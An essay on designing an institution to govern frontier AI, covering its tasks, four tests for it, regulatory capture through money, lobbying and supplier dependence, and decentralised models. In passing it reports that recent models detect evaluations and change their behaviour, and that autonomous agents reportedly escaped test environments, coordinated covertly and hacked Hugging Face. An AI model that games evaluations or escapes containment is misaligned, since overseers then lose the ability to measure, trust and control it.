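# What an Institution Would Need in Order to Govern Advanced AI

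## The job to be done and the four requirements

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that developers build on them. Governing it means deciding what anyone may build and release, and with which safeguards, and then enforcing those decisions. For now, developers make most of these decisions. *Architecture Without an Architect?*, by the legal scholar Chesterman (2026), points out that a few private companies choose what to build, how quickly, and when to release it, although states keep strong powers over markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves. Several people have argued that neither companies nor a single government should be trusted with this job, and that it needs a body that no one can take over through monopoly power or wealth. Such a body might be one organisation or a linked set of them. Anyone designing one, or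 judging a proposal for one, first needs to know what work it would do.

### What governing frontier AI involves

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions for international bodies, four for research and access and four for making and enforcing rules. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of 49 proposals for new bodies, adds emergency response. These functions can be grouped into six tasks for a governing body's staff: setting standards, testing models, verifying compliance, stopping dangerous work, responding to incidents and sharing benefits.

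Standards come first because the other tasks require something to measure against. A standard might require a developer to assess a model's risks before training or release, protect its parameters from theft, and monitor it for problems afterwards. Testing means running the model to learn what it can do and whether it will do harm. The results must be interpreted carefully because recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, as Rost notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

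Verification is checking, by inspection or technical means, that a developer or state is keeping to a rule. A verifier might check whether a company ran the tests it reported, whereas a tester examines the model itself. In *The AI power paradox* (2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then led the developer Inflection AI, suggest applying the monitoring methods of arms control to advanced chips and data centres.

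Stopping dangerous work covers halting a training run, blocking a release and pulling a model off the market. Before release, the authority has only one company to deal with, but once a developer publishes open weights (a trained model's numerical parameters, which anyone can download, run and alter), copies may be on machines that no authority can identify. Bremmer and Suleyman would still empower an international body to take down an extremely dangerous upload, but this helps only if the body acts before people have copied the file.

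Incident response has recently become a practical matter. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a swarm of autonomous agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments in July 2026, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. After such an event, somebody has to collect the facts, warn others and order a fix. According to a commentary from the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, AI incidents are reported inconsistently, if at all, and without shared categories nobody can compare one failure with another.

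Sharing benefits means giving countries that lack computing power, training or money a way to use advanced AI. Ho and colleagues suggest, as one of their more speculative points, that this access could give states a reason to join a safety agency. Sharing is also in tension with the other tasks, because a general-purpose system has harmful uses wherever it is used.

No institution does all six today. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to demand documents from developers, run evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also restrict access to a model, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). In the United States, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House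 accord on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, its four layers are internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and a committee of each company's own board. Under a separate executive order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets standards for frontier models and decides which models they cover. Internationally, the standards organisations ISO and IEC write technical norms, and the United Nations runs a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue. Stronger international arrangements are mainly still requests. In September 2026 some twenty governments and the European Commission asked UN members to explore a new institution, but the United States and China did not sign, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Grupo de países quer criar um órgão de supervisão global da IA*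 (2026).

### Four failures and the tests against them

The four requirements come from separate arguments, since no single published text sets them out together. Each responds to a particular way a governing body could go wrong.

A single actor could gain control of the institution. One way is capture, where a body's decisions are steered towards the interests of those it is meant to govern, or of whoever funds it. Even without capture, one official may hold too much power. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both writes the standards and decides which models fall under them, with no outside party equipped to catch errors. The remedy is decentralisation, so that winning over one participant does not give anyone control of the whole body. One version is polycentric governance, in which many partly independent centres of decision check and learn from one another.

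A body that nobody has captured can still do its job badly, and outsiders may have no way to make it explain itself. The White House accord, for example, provides for auditors but little external accountability. The auditors report to the company's own board, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord carries no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply.

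The durability requirement is meant to guard against both outright abandonment and quieter decay. After the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, governments on several continents founded safety institutes. As an example of decay, Chesterman recalls that within two years the British and American institutes had been renamed, and the 2025 summit had dropped "safety" from its title in favour of "AI Action".

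The last failure is that companies can escape the rules by moving work to a more permissive country. Bremmer and Suleyman argue that AI safety is only as good as the worst-governed country or company, because one dangerous system can do damage everywhere. The institution therefore needs global reach.

The "pass" column below gives the wording of each test. The other two columns set out what earns a lower grade.

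| Requirement | Pass | Partial | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralisation | No single government, company or funder can alone dictate or block the body's decisions | Nobody can dictate alone, but somebody can block alone | One government, company or funder can dictate |
| External accountability | Someone outside the body can get the facts, demand reasons and impose a consequence | Outsiders can do one or two of these things | Outsiders learn only what the body chooses to tell them, and can do nothing about it |
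| Durability | The body keeps its purpose for 50 years or more, through changes of founders and funders, and can still correct its own rules | It has kept its purpose so far but is younger than 50 years, or it cannot correct its own rules | It has lost its purpose, or would end if one founder or funder left |
| Global reach | The body's decisions take effect wherever frontier AI is built, including the United States and China | They take effect in some of those places, or touch developers there only indirectly, through rules on what they may sell elsewhere | They take effect in none of those places unless developers choose to comply |

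Rost uses four grades: strong, adequate, strained and failing. Both strong and adequate count as a pass here, so a body can still pass with a small gap that leaves the core of a requirement intact.

A judge should grade how an institution works in practice, whatever its charter provides. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, gives an example from the European Union, where national parliaments can object that a draft law should be left to member states. If enough of them object, the Commission must review the draft. In 2012 twelve parliaments objected to a regulation on the right to collective action, and the Commission withdrew it. But the Commission attributed the withdrawal to a lack of support among governments in the Council, and it could have kept the proposal despite the objections, so the parliaments had little more than a right to be heard. If an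 institution has only been proposed, the judge can assess only its charter, and every grade is provisional.

The tests should follow the order of the table. Decentralisation and accountability show whether the body's power is safe to create. Durability and reach show how long and how far that power would extend, and a captured body that lasted for generations and reached every country would be worse than none. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, similarly argue that locking in an inadequate central body could be worse than leaving governance fragmented. Reach can come last, even though a body without it governs nothing, because it can grow. Cihon and colleagues note that the trade and ozone regimes took in members and deepened their commitments over time, whereas whoever holds a veto has little reason to surrender it.

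The judge should reject a proposal that fails any of the four tests, even if it does well on the others. Rost treats failure on any one of his dimensions the same way, though he concedes that real institutions do not satisfy all of them perfectly. A partial grade means that the proposal needs specific repairs, which the judge should list.

### How other published lists compare

Bremmer and Suleyman want AI governance to be precautionary, agile, inclusive, impermeable and targeted. Precautionary governance prevents harms and requires developers to show that a system is safe. Agile governance corrects course as the technology changes. To be inclusive, it must let companies help make the rules and sign the agreements. To be impermeable, it must cover every country and every link in the supply chain. Targeted governance uses different tools for different risks.

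Rost takes six dimensions from political theory. Legitimacy requires reasons that the people bound by a decision could reasonably accept. Accountability requires information, debate and judgment, which is close to the wording of the test above. Corrigibility is the power to correct or shut down what is being governed. Non-domination means nobody has unchecked power to interfere in other people's lives. Subsidiarity means making each decision at the lowest level that can make it well. Institutional resilience means failing gracefully, without a single point of collapse.

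Cihon and colleagues compare one central AI organisation with many scattered ones, so they offer considerations rather than requirements. Political power and efficient participation favour the central body. Slowness, brittleness and the trade-off between wide membership and strict rules count against it. Forum shopping, in which states pick the venue that suits them, and policy coordination could favour either arrangement.

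| | Bremmer and Suleyman | Rost | Cihon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralisation | Inclusive, in part | Non-domination, subsidiarity | Brittleness (capture) |
| External accountability | None | Accountability | None |
| Durability | Agile, in part | Resilience | Brittleness (failure to adapt) |
| Global reach | Impermeable | None | Breadth against depth, forum shopping |
| Speed | Agile | None | Slowness |
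| Technical competence | Targeted | Assumed by all six | Efficiency (scarce experts) |
| Legitimacy | Inclusive, in part | Legitimacy | Participation, in part |
| Power to enforce | Impermeable, in part | Corrigibility | Political power |

Surprisingly, Bremmer and Suleyman's column has a blank for accountability. They warn governments about capture, but none of their five principles gives outsiders any power over the governing body itself. Their inclusive principle also lets the governed companies take part in governance. To balance this, they reserve a final veto for states. If each state held that veto separately, the body could score no higher than "partial" on decentralisation.

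Rost's missing entry is easier to explain. He built the dimensions to judge proposals for giving an AI system a governing role, then applied them to six existing arrangements, ranging from sentencing software in US state courts to developers' voluntary commitments. A state court does not need its authority to extend to China. The test here concerns whom the regulator answers to, but his accountability grades tend to reflect whether others answer to it. He rates the US Food and Drug Administration strong, for example, largely because device makers must answer to it. His example of central banks fits the test better because they publish minutes, testify before legislatures, and can lose their leaders through the appointments process.

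### What the four tests leave out

The four tests concern who controls the body, for how long and over what territory. They do not measure how well it works.

A body could pass all four tests and still be far too slow. Cihon and colleagues cite trade talks in which 19 countries took 8 months in 1947 to agree on a 26% tariff cut, while 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut in the round that opened in 1986. Wide membership and shared authority, which help a body pass the tests, both tend to add delay. The European experts surveyed in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) rated cooperation through the United Nations well below other forums, partly because they doubted its speed. The AI Office, which answers to a single executive, issued its first formal information requests 27 days after its powers began, going by the dates in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use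 Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It would be useful to know how many days any proposed body would take to get from an incident report to a binding order.

Technical competence is missing too. The European Union's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts supports the work, but outside advisers cannot replace staff who can run the tests themselves. Bremmer and Suleyman argue that regulators need direct access to the leading models and the talent to use it. Decentralisation makes that talent harder to recruit, since every separate body must hire from the same small pool of specialists. More fundamentally, Rost worries that overseers may become less capable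 than the systems they oversee.

Legitimacy is different from accountability. Ten rich countries could form a club that answers fully to their own parliaments but binds a hundred other countries that had no say. Current AI governance is close to this. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 members belonged to all of the seven most important AI governance initiatives, and that a hundred states belonged to none. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) includes a proposal for hearings before decisions, with the UN's periodic review of human rights as one model. Hearings would help, but a state that is heard and cannot vote may not feel bound by the result.

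Of the omissions, enforcement is the closest to a requirement already on the list, since a decision that developers ignore has not taken effect. But developers might follow a body's decisions for years out of goodwill, and the body might have no way to compel the first one that refuses. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives top marks to a regulator with guaranteed independence, broad investigative powers and direct means of enforcement. Few international bodies have anything like that. *Advancing a Global Framework* identifies weak compliance and light consequences for violations as problems. Its main remedy is to tie violations to a country's international reputation, which seems a weak deterrent for a government that expects a decisive advantage from AI.

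Stronger penalties discourage the states that matter most from joining. Cihon and colleagues point to the 2015 Paris climate agreement, whose negotiators settled for pledges with few legal obligations so that the US president could join without the Senate. This made the agreement much weaker, and the United States left anyway. So beside any grade for global reach, a judge should write what penalty a developer would face for refusing and who would impose it.

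## How money or a monopoly could capture the body

A body that can block a release or fine a developer is worth controlling, and stronger penalties make control more valuable. In his classic account, *The theory of economic regulation*, the economist George Stigler (1971) argued that the regulated industry usually ends up in control.

### Why a few companies can outbid the public

Stigler argued that an industry can use the state's power to coerce, which no company has, to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. He expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over who can enter its market. In American aviation, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not approved a single new trunk airline since it was created in 1938.

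An industry can defeat the much larger public when each person loses only a little. Stigler put the cost of America's oil import quotas at $5 billion or more a year, or about $25 a person. Few people would study oil policy to save $25, and they could not vote on it separately because an election bundles hundreds of issues into one choice. The oil companies had far more at stake, so campaigning was worth the money. A politician who refused them could expect a well-funded opponent and little thanks from voters.

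Frontier AI fits this account well. Stigler guessed that concentrated industries can put more resources into politics, and only a few companies build frontier models. A weak safety rule puts everyone at risk, including people in countries with no say over it.

Stigler's own evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s, American states set looser weight limits for trucks where farmers owned many of them and where railways faced less competition from trucks because their average hauls were longer. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. In his study of licensing in eleven occupations, more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant.

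In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) complain that later scholars found capture too easily, often by assuming that whoever gained from a rule had arranged it. They reserve the word for cases where an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They also distinguish degrees of capture. Under weak capture, the public gets less from regulation than it should but is still better off than with none. Under strong capture, abolishing or completely replacing the regulator would leave the public better off. In the book's conclusion, they suspect that most regulatory systems are weakly captured and that strong capture is much rarer. If so, finding some industry influence in a governing body is normally a reason to repair that body.

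Stigler worried about companies that want rules to keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which companies get rules loosened or left unenforced. This looks like the greater danger for AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to shut out competitors. It also points out that other groups, such as lawyers, media companies, schools and the healthcare industry, could try to sway an AI regulator because AI threatens their incomes.

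### Budgets and later jobs

Whoever can cut a body's budget can influence it without giving an order. A director who gets 40% of the body's income from one company will hesitate before halting that company's training run. A body that could not keep inspecting for a year after losing its largest payer is vulnerable to this pressure. The usual defence is a compulsory levy on all developers, fixed by formula for several years and backed by a cash reserve. Past revenue is a safer base for the levy than current training runs, because a levy on current runs would reduce the body's income every time it stopped one.

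Money can also reach officials personally. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed paying enforcers enough that they would not risk their jobs for a bribe. In a simplified version of their model, an official earns w a year and could earn w₀ elsewhere. The chance of detection is d, and an official who is caught loses the job. With a discount rate of r, the extra pay is worth (w − w₀)/r today if it would otherwise continue indefinitely. The official refuses a bribe b when

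d(w − w₀)/r ≥ b

Suppose an official has a 10% chance of being caught taking a bribe, the job pays $100,000 a year more than the alternative, and the discount rate is 5%. The extra pay is then worth $2 million today. A 10% chance of losing it costs the official $200,000 on average, so the official gains by taking any larger bribe. In Olken's version in *Corruption Lecture*, an official who is caught also loses the bribe, which raises the threshold only to about $222,000.

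Now suppose that a developer hints that officials who help it can later get a job there worth $1 million more than their other prospects. That is five times the threshold. To match it, the body would have to either raise the premium to $500,000 a year or catch half of all such bargains. Even this is too optimistic, because taking a job is legal and nobody needs to have said anything improper. If the chance of detection is close to zero, no salary is high enough to deter the official.

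A better defence penalises taking the job, because a job is easy to see. The body could hold back part of each senior official's pay for five years after departure and cancel it if the official joins a company it governs. A fund of $1 million would offset the value of the job in the example. Some specialists would refuse to work on these terms, so the rule should cover only people who decide on licences and penalties. An outside tribunal should rule on forfeits, since the body would otherwise profit from finding its former officials at fault. Olken raises a similar problem with Becker and Stigler's suggestion of charging officials an entry fee, because the fee would tempt the state to dismiss them without cause.

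The warning sign is a series of officials leaving to work for companies whose cases they decided. Carpenter and Moss describe an American telecommunications commissioner who cast pivotal votes in several industry-friendly decisions and joined a regulated company as a vice-president little more than a year later. They consider capture plausible in that case but far from proven.

Two field studies in Olken's lecture suggest how far such incentives work. After a crackdown on hospital purchasing began in Buenos Aires in 1996, prices for identical supplies fell by about 15% in the first nine months and were still about 10% below their original level after monitoring eased. Better pay for purchasing officers was linked to lower prices only once monitoring had eased, and the researchers found no sign that pay mattered when they did not account for monitoring. In Indonesia, Olken raised the chance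 that government auditors would inspect a village road project from 4% to 100%. The share of spending that went missing fell from about 28% to 19%, but project officials' relatives became more likely to get paid work on the roads, and the auditors did not check for that.

*Corruption in Developing Countries* (Olken and Pande, 2012) reports this pattern more widely, with officials responding to incentives and many then finding a way around the new rule. A governing body that restricts the jobs its officials can take after they leave should therefore expect consultancies, speaking fees and jobs for spouses, and should write the forfeiture rule to cover them.

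### Dependence on the industry's knowledge

Developers know far more about their models than any regulator does. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how officials who recognise their own ignorance turn for expertise to the dominant technology companies, which have interests of their own. A company can influence these officials without lying, by choosing which tests to run and which results to emphasise. It can also overwhelm them with material, a tactic that the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). Over time, officials may adopt the industry's assumptions without noticing, which Carpenter and Moss call cultural capture.

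Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in 2026 that "you cannot govern a technology you do not understand." According to IPS Journal, Yoshua Bengio of the UN's scientific panel was the only speaker at that briefing from outside the AI industry, apart from member states' representatives. Diplomats are therefore learning about AI mainly from the people they might have to govern.

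For the best-known study of capture in AI policy, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about who was influencing it and how. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture in 10, information management in 9, and media capture and cultural capture through status in 7 each. These counts show how many experts thought of each channel of influence, not how much it changed policy. The experts worried mostly about getting no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. The interviews took place before the election spending of 2026.

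One warning sign of capture is that the body cannot check a company's safety claim without that company's help. Another is having staff on loan from developers, particularly if they work on their employer's case. To guard against capture, the body needs a legal right to the models and test records, staff who can run the tests themselves, and money for independent researchers to challenge what companies submit. This is expensive, and the small size of the European Union's evaluation unit suggests that even a large regulator may struggle to afford it.

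### Lobbying, elections and lawsuits

American AI companies have greatly increased their lobbying. From July to September 2026, Nvidia spent $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a company record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The $7.5 million in the headline is higher than the sum of these figures because the companies use different accounting methods. The Project On Government Oversight, the watchdog group that produced the higher count, estimates that the three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, half of it in 2026.

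Anthropic spent $5.64 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026 and OpenAI spent $3.75 million, totals that include the half-year figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. In 2025, Anthropic spent slightly over $1 million in its largest quarter, and OpenAI never reached that level, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Older technology companies still spend more. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), slightly more than the filed figures for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI combined.

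These are small sums for the companies. Nvidia's market value is about $6 trillion, and its record quarter of lobbying cost less than a millionth of that. If a rule could reduce the company's value by even 1%, or about $60 billion, Nvidia could spend far more on lobbying before it stopped being worthwhile.

Election spending is larger and goes mainly through super PACs, American committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which favours light federal regulation, started in August 2025 and raised $50.3 million that year. According to NOTUS, almost all of it came from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each. A rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief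 executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to an affiliated nonprofit on condition that the money did not go to elections.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million on the 2026 midterms and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. The most expensive contest was a New York primary in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing Alex Bores, the architect of the state's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost. This is close to Stigler's description of an industry trying to replace a politician who had refused it, except that part of the same industry paid to support him.

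The side asking for regulation spent more in the elections than the side opposing it, although Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told reporters that "all the money" was on the side of no regulation. But some of the money for regulation came from people who run a company that the rules would govern, and a developer can support strict rules while steering them to suit itself.

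The effect of the money is hard to judge. Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races, with two still uncalled, but many of them held safe seats. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17. Leading the Future also spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, Florida's incoming governor, who then publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. The Straits Times' *US midterms* concludes that most of the biggest spenders, including AI backers, got little for their money.

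One reason is that voters were paying attention. In the exit polls, two-thirds said that AI would do more harm than good. Stigler's account depends on the public barely noticing what a policy costs it, which may well happen with a technical standard written two years after an election. Blocking a law is also easier than passing one. Most bills need 60 votes in the US Senate, so a group that wants no regulation can succeed with far fewer supporters there.

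Politicians would appoint a governing body's leaders and approve its funds, so its independence would be at risk if the companies it governs, or their executives, were major donors to those politicians. The body could not rewrite a country's campaign laws, but it could require licensed developers to disclose political gifts, including those made personally by senior executives, since Brockman's came from personal wealth. Several appointing authorities and staggered terms would also limit how much one election could change.

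Companies can also threaten regulators. Carpenter and Moss cite models in which an official wants to serve the public but backs down for fear of legal or political retaliation. A threat costs less than a bribe because the company has to act on it only if the official doesn't back down. If a lawsuit would consume half of a regulator's annual budget, the regulator may settle or choose a smaller target. The warning sign is a record of tough orders against small developers and quiet settlements with rich ones. To resist threats, the body needs a legal fund separate from its operating budget, protection for staff who act in good faith, and a rule that safety orders stay in force during an appeal unless a court suspends them.

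### Dependence on suppliers' computers

A supplier can have power over a body without paying it anything. The International Criminal Court relied on Microsoft for email and office software when President Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, in response to the court's actions concerning Israel and the United States. The sanctions barred American companies from providing services to Khan. In May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

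Microsoft said that it never stopped or suspended services to the court itself, and that it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the official's disconnection. It is unclear who decided to disconnect the account. Either way, the government of a country that is not a member of the court disrupted the chief prosecutor's work through a supplier. In October 2025, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany.

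An AI governing body would be more exposed than the court. It would need large numbers of advanced chips to test models, and would probably rent them from companies that also build models. It might also use one developer's AI system to examine another's. Donations would not solve this. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) argues that a proposed UN-backed AI fund could deepen dependence on dominant companies if they contribute the computing power, models and training. It adds that a country can build its own data centres and still rely on Nvidia's chips and American cloud services.

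The body should test once a year whether it could work for a month without its largest supplier. If it could not, that supplier, or the government with authority over it, could stop the body's work. The body should keep its records and email on systems it controls, own enough chips for urgent tests, and rent the rest from suppliers in at least two jurisdictions. Full independence is unrealistic while so few companies make advanced chips.

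### Telling influence from capture

Developers can fairly reply that a regulator that refused to listen to them would write bad rules, and that a rule that changes after a company objects may have changed because it was wrong. Carpenter and Moss ask anyone alleging capture to show three things: what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of that shift.

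Capture might explain why the White House accord has no penalties, but the evidence does not prove it. Three of the signatories had just had their most expensive quarter of lobbying. Lobbying filings list bills, subjects and government offices, but companies do not have to disclose which outcome they asked for. An administration that already preferred light regulation might also have offered the same deal without any lobbying.

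Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases of capture. The standard is right for condemning a regulator but too demanding for deciding on safeguards. For example, restricting an official's next job doesn't require proof that the official sold a decision.

A new body could also collect the missing evidence itself. It would publish a first draft of each rule before meeting developers, then record every requested change, who asked for it and whether staff accepted it. Independent specialists would review the accepted changes without knowing who had requested them. If they endorsed 80% of the changes from companies and 80% of those from universities, the companies would probably be contributing expertise. If they endorsed only 40% of the changes from companies but 80% of those from universities, the body would be accepting weaker arguments from companies, and somebody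 should find out why. The body could also check whether officials who later joined the industry had accepted more of its requests than other officials had.

This method would miss agenda-setting, the channel named most often by the experts in Wei and colleagues' study, because there are no changes to review if nobody drafts a rule. To detect agenda-setting, outsiders could compare the body's work programme with its incident reports and ask why no rule yet covers a recurring type of failure.

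## Spreading authority: decentralisation

Spreading authority among several boards should make a governing body harder to capture, but it may not help if the boards all depend on the same funder or rent computers from the same supplier. A judge applying the decentralisation test therefore has to examine the boards' funding and suppliers as well as their voting rules.

### Four things to spread

A body can spread its decisions, expertise, funding and infrastructure. It spreads decisions by having several boards, each appointed by different people, vote on them. It spreads expertise when more than one institute can test a model and challenge another's result. It spreads funding and infrastructure when it could carry on after losing any one funder or any one supplier of chips, data centres or software.

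Spreading authority across many institutions can achieve little if they all depend on the same few funders or suppliers. Universities, for example, have expertise on hundreds of campuses. Stanger (2026) writes in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* that she once thought them the obvious governors of AI, but changed her mind because leading universities increasingly depend on frontier laboratories for computing power and research credits. She would instead build a federation of civil-society institutions such as public libraries, starting with 100 to 150 of them at a cost of $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, which she thinks philanthropy could pay. That would avoid dependence on the laboratories, but if a single foundation paid most of the bill, the federation might come to depend on that foundation instead.

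To check for this, a judge can list who appoints each board, who employs its experts, who pays it and whose computers it uses. Anyone listed for most of the boards may be able to control the whole body.

### The case for many centres

The modern idea of polycentric governance began with an argument about American cities. Mid-twentieth-century reformers saw the many overlapping local governments around a big city as chaos and wanted one government for each metropolitan area. In 1961 the political scientist Vincent Ostrom and his colleagues Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren replied that many formally independent decision-making centres could work as a system if they competed, made contracts with one another and had some way to settle disputes. They added that formally independent centres may not act independently, and that only evidence can show whether they do in a particular case.

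Elinor Ostrom, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, studied policing with her colleagues in the 1970s. They found no large, centralised police department that outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods. But metropolitan areas were more efficient when many departments patrolled the streets and only a few organisations supplied radio communications and crime laboratories. An AI governing body could copy this by having many teams of evaluators share a few secure testing centres. Sharing would save resources, but whoever ran the centres could shut the evaluators out.

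Ostrom went on to study fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had governed themselves, in some cases for centuries. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* identifies three features of those that lasted. The people who used the resource governed it and lived with the results, they learned what the rules needed to be by enforcing them, and they had several overlapping ways to catch violations. The essay applies the second feature to medicine, arguing that oncologists find out how AI behaves in cancer care by using it, so no central regulator could have that knowledge in advance. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point using James Scott's account of how central planners' schemes fail when they suppress practical local knowledge.

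The comparison is weak in one respect, because a fisher who takes too much will have fewer fish next year, whereas a developer who releases a dangerous model may pass most of the harm to strangers. Self-government by developers therefore lacks the first feature. The Cosmos Institute also warns that "community" control can pass to an organised minority, since the people who attend meetings tend to be activists, academics and professionals.

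Subsidiarity, a principle with roots in Catholic social teaching, assigns each task to the lowest level of authority that can handle it. Farmers around Valencia, Spain, have shared irrigation water this way for nearly a thousand years. Local associations divide the water in each canal and monitor their own members, while a water court settles disputes between communities.

A hospital can decide whether an AI diagnostic tool suits its patients, and a national institute can test whether a model gives dangerous advice in the local language. Neither can protect people if a model released in another country helps someone make a pathogen. The Cosmos Institute accepts that states must act, alone or together, on the security of model weights and the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It also concedes that a few laboratories build the strongest models, and that local checks on how people use AI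 will not change this.

Size can also weaken a body's accountability to its own members. Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, model members who share the cost of a centre and can leave it if the centre cheats them. Suppose the centre costs κ a year, which m members, including its leader, split equally. When one member leaves, everyone else's share rises by κ/(m(m − 1)), so each departure hurts the leader less as the group grows. If members may leave once a year, the fear of losing one deters cheating only when

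m(m − 1) ≤ ακδ / (d(1 − δ))

Here d is what the leader gains each year by cheating one member, α is the chance that this member notices and leaves, and δ is the chance that the arrangement continues for another year. With a cost of $100 million, a gain of $5 million, α = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the limit is ten members, so thirty countries would need at least three centres. If members could leave only every five years, the limit would fall to four.

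Audits, courts or several members leaving together can keep a larger group honest, so a real institution could exceed these numbers. A system with many centres may not stay decentralised, however. When Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran the game with groups of 30 AI agents, several centres repeatedly formed, but members moved to the larger ones to save money, were exploited, left and started again. In AI governance, exit is also dangerous in a way the model leaves out, because a country that can leave to punish a bad regulator can also leave a good one to protect its own developers.

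### A network of evaluators, or a collection of institutions

The most recent proposal for spreading authority responds to a call, led by Finland and Norway in September 2026, for a new international institution. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports the call's demands for compulsory testing and independent evaluation but doubts that a new central institution is the right way to meet them. His model is internet security. After the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, disrupted much of the internet in 1988, incident-response teams multiplied in different countries and industries without a global security authority over them. From 1990, a forum called FIRST let these teams share what they learned.

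Komaitis would connect national AI safety institutes in the same way. An evaluation in London should be comparable with one in Nairobi, and evaluators elsewhere should be able to reproduce a benchmark from Singapore. This would require common standards, secure ways to exchange sensitive findings, accreditation for institutes that handle frontier models, and controlled access to those models. He wants no single actor to control the knowledge needed to govern AI.

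This is a good way to spread expertise, and a researcher in Nairobi may well notice problems that one in California misses. But her finding will not stop a release in California unless an American authority acts on it. Common standards also carry a risk, because if every institute uses the same flawed benchmark, they will all miss the same danger. Each should therefore spend part of its time on tests it designed itself.

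The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that AI will be governed by a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with different members and tasks, none of which has authority over the others. Climate policy works this way, with treaties, a scientific panel, development banks, funds and groups of cities. The paper gives three reasons for its prediction. Governing AI involves too many different tasks for one institution, some tasks suit a small group of countries while others need every country, and a regime complex can start without a treaty.

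The paper also acknowledges that such a system may leave gaps, repeat work and make it harder to hold governments to account. It cites cyberspace as a warning, because disagreement among the major powers there has led to extreme fragmentation. A collection of institutions may also have nobody able to act quickly. Chehadé used to run ICANN, which coordinates the internet's names and addresses. In *AI's Pugwash Moment*, he and Slaughter favour networks for spreading technology and harmonising rules, but they conclude that AI also needs a hierarchical international institution, because a hub that gathers information cannot act on it quickly.

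### What one central body does better

Cihon and colleagues give the fullest account of decentralisation's disadvantages, the first of which is less political weight. From 1987 the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Environmental agreements had no common authority to resolve this conflict between protecting the ozone layer and limiting climate change, and it lasted for decades. The World Trade Organization (WTO), by contrast, became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules.

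A central body is also cheaper to run and to take part in. With many bodies, governments pay for several secretariats, send delegations to several sets of meetings and file several reports. Poorer countries and charities drop out first, so a decentralised system can end up with fewer participants than a centralised one.

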